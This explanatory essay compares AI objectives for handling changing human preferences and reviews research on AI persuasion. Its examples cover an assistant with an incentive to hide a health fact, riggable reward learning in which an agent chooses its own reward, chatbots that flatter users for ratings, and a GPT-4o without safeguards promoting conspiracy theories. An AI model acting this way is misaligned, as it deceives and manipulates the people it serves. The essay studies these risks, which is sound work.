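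One might object that the model leaves out something important, which in Tom's case is whether the AI's material is true. A model that recorded beliefs separately, along with the facts, would show Bob's beliefs getting less accurate and Tom's getting more accurate. Carroll and colleagues answer that it would be very hard to include everything relevant. That answer is more convincing in Diana's case, because she may have learned nothing about exercise. Even with a perfect record of her beliefs, the AI couldn't determine whether to side with her when she is tired or when she is energetic.

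### Eight objectives

The eight objectives differ in which reward function they use to score each step. Tom's numbers match Bob's, so the last column also applies to Tom.

| Objective | Reward function that scores each step | What the AI does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one he has at that step | Influences him if there are at least three steps |
| Final | The one he has at the end | Influences him, even if there is only one step |
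| Initial | The one he had at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-shift | The one he would have had at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | The one he has at that step, but his reward functions must develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The one he has now, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One that the designers have chosen as correct | Depends on their choice |
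| ParetoUD | Every one he could come to have, and each must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already pursue some of these objectives, though their designers did not choose them. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time comes close to optimising real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them.

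Several objectives that protect Bob in this example fail in others. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts interacting with him, an AI that optimizes his initial reward function keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have given up those beliefs. Optimizing initial reward can also lead the AI to change a person's life in ways he will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, and he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that optimizes his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. A myopic system can still recommend clickbait, which earns a high immediate reward but later leaves the user disillusioned.

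### When the AI misreads the change

Much depends on the reason for a change. For example, suppose an assistant orders dinner for Alice once a week for two weeks. Soup is worth 6 to her in both weeks. She scores curry at 8 in the first week and 2 in the second, and the assistant can foresee both curry scores.

In one version, she finds out between the two dinners that the curry contains far more salt than she thought, which is bad for her blood pressure. The curry was worth 2 all along, so the assistant should order soup twice. In the other version, she always knew about the salt but stops liking curry between the dinners, so the assistant should order curry in the first week and soup in the second.

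An assistant that maximizes real-time reward orders curry and then soup, which is right if her taste changed. If she was learning, it has served her a harmful dinner that she liked only because she didn't know what was in it. An assistant that maximizes final reward applies her second-week scores to both dinners and orders soup twice. This is right if she was learning, but if her taste changed, it treats her earlier taste as an error and deprives her of a curry she would have enjoyed.

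Under initial reward, the assistant orders curry twice, which is wrong for the second week in either version. The mistake is worse if she was learning, because her original tastes, combined with the facts about salt, already favoured soup. Designers could fix this by updating the reward function whenever she learns something. But if they mistook a change of taste for learning, an assistant could put her off curry because soup is easier to order, and the reward function would be updated as if she had learned something.

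Natural-shift reward has the same weakness when the AI is the only source of information. Suppose nobody else would have told Alice about the salt. Without the assistant, she would have kept scoring curry at 8, so the assistant keeps ordering it even after telling her. Ignoring her new scores would be sensible if the assistant had put her off curry with a trick. Designers who mistook the trick for teaching would let her new scores count, and so lose that protection.

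Privileged reward requires someone to say which scores are correct. If Alice was learning, her informed scores are the obvious choice. If her taste changed, each set of scores is right for its own week, and privileging the later set treats her earlier, harmless taste as a mistake. Designers who mistook her learning for a change of taste might give her uninformed scores as much authority as her informed ones, out of respect for her choices.

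Under both real-time and final reward, the confusion also gives the assistant an incentive not to mention the salt. If it says nothing and Alice doesn't find out, she scores two curries at 8 + 8 = 16. If it tells her before the first dinner, the best it can do is two soups, for 12. The incentive disappears if the designers score the dinners by Alice's tastes and the true facts about salt, because two curries then score 4 whether or not she knows. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar objective as a way to discourage deception, but it requires separating beliefs from tastes, which their model doesn't do.

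### Giving every reward function a veto

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, has two requirements. First, the AI's policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. Second, no other policy that meets the first requirement may be better according to one of those reward functions without being worse according to another.

Suppose that without the assistant, Alice eats a sandwich each week, worth 5 by either set of scores, for a total of 10. Two soups are worth 12 by both sets, so they pass. Curry followed by soup is worth 14 by her first-week scores but only 8 by her second-week scores, so it fails. The assistant therefore orders soup twice, and its designers don't need to know whether Alice is learning or her taste is changing. Two soups are the best choice if she is learning, and only 2 points worse than curry followed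 by soup if her taste is changing.

The drawback is much greater for Tom. Before he has seen the evidence, he scores being shown it at −100, so the only policy the objective allows is to leave him alone. With this objective, we don't have to decide whether Bob or Tom has been misled, but an ignorant person's reward function can rule out a policy that scores well under an informed person's.

The veto can also block useful actions because it extends to every reward function that the AI *could* produce, even those it never would. If a more persuasive assistant could convince Alice that soup is poisonous, the reward function she would then have could veto the soup. This objective may therefore allow an AI to do less as its power over people grows.

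Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction is actually guaranteed to meet only the first requirement, since two soups beat two sandwiches by both of Alice's reward functions. But Kanwal and Tran are right that the objective would often leave an AI with nothing to do. Carroll and colleagues list the best policies for five examples, and in four of them the best policy under ParetoUD is inaction or the default. In the fifth, the AI makes a man anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, a policy that Carroll and colleagues find hard to judge.

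### Learning that the AI cannot steer

Designers can also restrict how an AI learns what to aim for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that acts while still learning its reward function. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking either parent. The answer becomes the child's reward function. Success is easier for a banker, so the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

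A learning process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the expected learned reward function is the same whatever the agent does next. In symbols, the sum

Σ P(h | policy) × (expected reward function after history h)

has the same value for every policy, where a history h is a complete record of actions and observations. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only finding out about a fact that its actions can't alter. The probability of a reward function R after history h must then have the form

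P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where μ stands for the possible environments. The agent's actions affect what evidence it sees about μ, but not which reward function goes with μ.

If the parents always agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

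Riggable processes can produce absurd behaviour. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point a doctor would get. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 according to either reward function. In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it gave each reward function half weight, so it pursued the banker's money and got an apparent score of 4.9. Either parent would have confirmed the doctor's reward function, by which the agent scored −0.1.

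Unriggable processes rule this out but still allow some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for winning a chess game, in which a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it rewards losing instead. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the one the agent is rewarded for making win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

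The same conditions apply to a real change of taste, with Alice at breakfast and Alice at dinner in place of the parents. If she reliably says at breakfast that she wants salad and at dinner that she wants a burger, an assistant that adopts whichever answer it hears can get the easier order by choosing when to ask. An uninfluenceable process would fix beforehand which answer counts, for example the one she gives at dinner. It can then handle her change of taste, provided the change happens whatever the assistant does.

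If the assistant changes someone's taste, perhaps by ordering so many burgers that she comes to love them, an uninfluenceable process can't adopt her new taste as its target unless the original target specified how to handle such changes. An unriggable process can adopt it if the assistant couldn't push her taste in a chosen direction. But an unriggable process excludes changes with a predictable direction, even welcome ones, such as when someone grows to love opera after the AI introduces her to it.

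Unriggability makes the expected reward function a martingale. Learning about a fixed taste also satisfies this condition, but so does drift without a trend, so again the condition can't distinguish the two. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process gives the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. In the example of the coin-tossing parents, one can pretend that the child has a fixed reward function to discover. That function is 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker" and 0.5B + 0.5D if they would disagree, where B is the banker's reward function and D is the doctor's. When the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is B.

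Neither condition favours informing people over manipulating them. Suppose the assistant knows about the salt and adopts whatever order Alice asks for. She will ask for soup if it tells her about the salt and curry if it doesn't. It can predict both answers, so it can rig the process by telling the truth. Alice couldn't have predicted what she would learn, but the condition depends on what the assistant knows.

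The designers could instead aim at what Alice would ask for if she knew the facts, which doesn't depend on what the assistant tells her. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more general remedy, which is to use the reward function that the process would have produced under some default policy, for instance if nobody had switched the AI on. This makes any process uninfluenceable. But if the default is that the AI stays off, the remedy has the same drawback as natural-shift reward, because it excludes anything that only the AI could have taught Alice.

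Even an uninfluenceable learning process might not protect Alice. If the designers fix the reward function as "give Alice whatever she asks for", there is nothing left to learn and so nothing to influence, but the AI still gains by getting her to ask for things that are easy to supply. Armstrong and colleagues say their conditions apply to the learning process, not the resulting behaviour. They also warn that a process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious limitation because designers usually want to be able to correct a system.

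### How AI systems change people's views

Recent experiments have tried to find out how much of an AI's influence comes from the information it gives. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Their average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale, a drop of 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time, with different participants:

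| Version of the conversation | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

In a second study, with a newer model, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered confidence by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from evidence and argument. But the first study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so framing may matter somewhat. Removing the facts also led the AI to tell more stories and appeal more to empathy, which evidently did much less to change people's minds.

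False information can also change people's beliefs. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Automated fact-checks rated 26.5% of the relevant claims for the theories as false, compared with 11.8% of those against them. Participants still thought the arguments for the theories were stronger and contained more new information.

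When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at 11.0. Part of the reason is that the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. But in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5.1 points under this instruction, and by more than 10 in each of the two studies without it. An AI can mislead people by selecting true statements and leaving out the context.

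Afterwards, the AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it started. We would expect this if people had changed their beliefs, since telling the diner that a favourable review was fake should also undo its effect. But withdrawing the false claims probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because belief ended below its original level. The AI also argued against the theory with new evidence.

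Autocomplete can influence people through more than the information in its suggestions. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social questions. These included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). People's attitudes moved towards the side that the writing assistant's suggestions favoured, and they moved further than when people only read the suggestions as static text. Most people who used the assistant didn't notice its bias or its influence.

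The difference suggests that writing the words matters, perhaps because people infer their opinions partly from their own actions. Participants may also have paid closer attention to suggestions they had to accept or reject. Either way, the attitudes the survey recorded combine taste and belief. For example, someone's view of the death penalty depends on how much they value retribution and on whether they think executions deter murder.

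*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) found that brief conversations with chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts caused this effect, while validation made people enjoy the chatbots. People saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. An AI that maximised people's ratings could therefore learn to flatter them and present only facts that support their views, and their ratings wouldn't reveal the problem.

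### A cap on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose to limit how far an AI may move people's preferences. Their measure compares the preferences that someone would be expected to have with the AI to those they would be expected to have under some baseline:

influence at time t = d( E[θₜ with the AI], E[θₜ under the baseline] ),

where d is a distance and E an average over what might happen. One cap applies to each step and another to the total. The baseline might be minimal intervention, or in education, a human tutor. A change that would have happened anyway uses up none of the allowance.

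Unlike Carroll and colleagues' cognitive state, θ here covers only preferences, and a separate variable covers beliefs. Showing Tom the evidence changes his beliefs, so it needn't count as influence on his preferences. Under a further rule, an AI must not, on average, worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences. This rule forbids turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and permits correcting Tom. In principle, then, the proposal distinguishes informing someone from manipulating them.

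In practice, a limit on how much an AI may change people's preferences may well count learning too. Nobody can observe preferences or beliefs directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices that preferences would lead to in a fixed situation. Suppose an AI raises the share of evenings on which a diner picks the new restaurant from 38% to 73%. The difference is 35 percentage points whether the AI shared an honest review, invented a false one or induced a craving. To isolate the change in preferences, the comparison would have to hold the diner's beliefs fixed, which requires evidence beyond these choices, such as bets. Without it, an AI that persuades people with accurate information uses up its allowance as fast as one that tricks them.

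Even with perfect measurements, some learning would count as influence, because Kanwal and Tran include practical goals among people's preferences, and those goals depend on beliefs about what works. Someone who takes up running to lower their blood pressure, and then learns that another exercise would work better, acquires a new goal even though their tastes haven't changed.

The formula can also miss manipulation because it compares averages. If an AI made Alice equally likely to end up loving or hating opera, her expected liking could stay the same and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, not just the average, would fix this.

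The conspiracy experiments suggest that the rule about factual errors would have to provide most of the protection, since apparent facts were the AI's most effective means of persuasion in both directions. Because accurate statements also led people to false conclusions, someone would have to check what people ended up believing as well as what the AI said. That is feasible for a claim about vaccines, but no fact settles how much Diana should care about exercise or how much anyone should value retribution. For changes like these, Kanwal and Tran offer the cap and three other rules. An AI shouldn't set people's immediate wants against their longer-term values, people should still endorse what happened when they look back, and the AI should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Endorsement in hindsight has the same weakness as final reward, because an AI that changes what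 people want also changes how they judge the result. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the cap, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention suits some people badly. For someone with an addiction, it could prevent the AI from doing much to change the craving.
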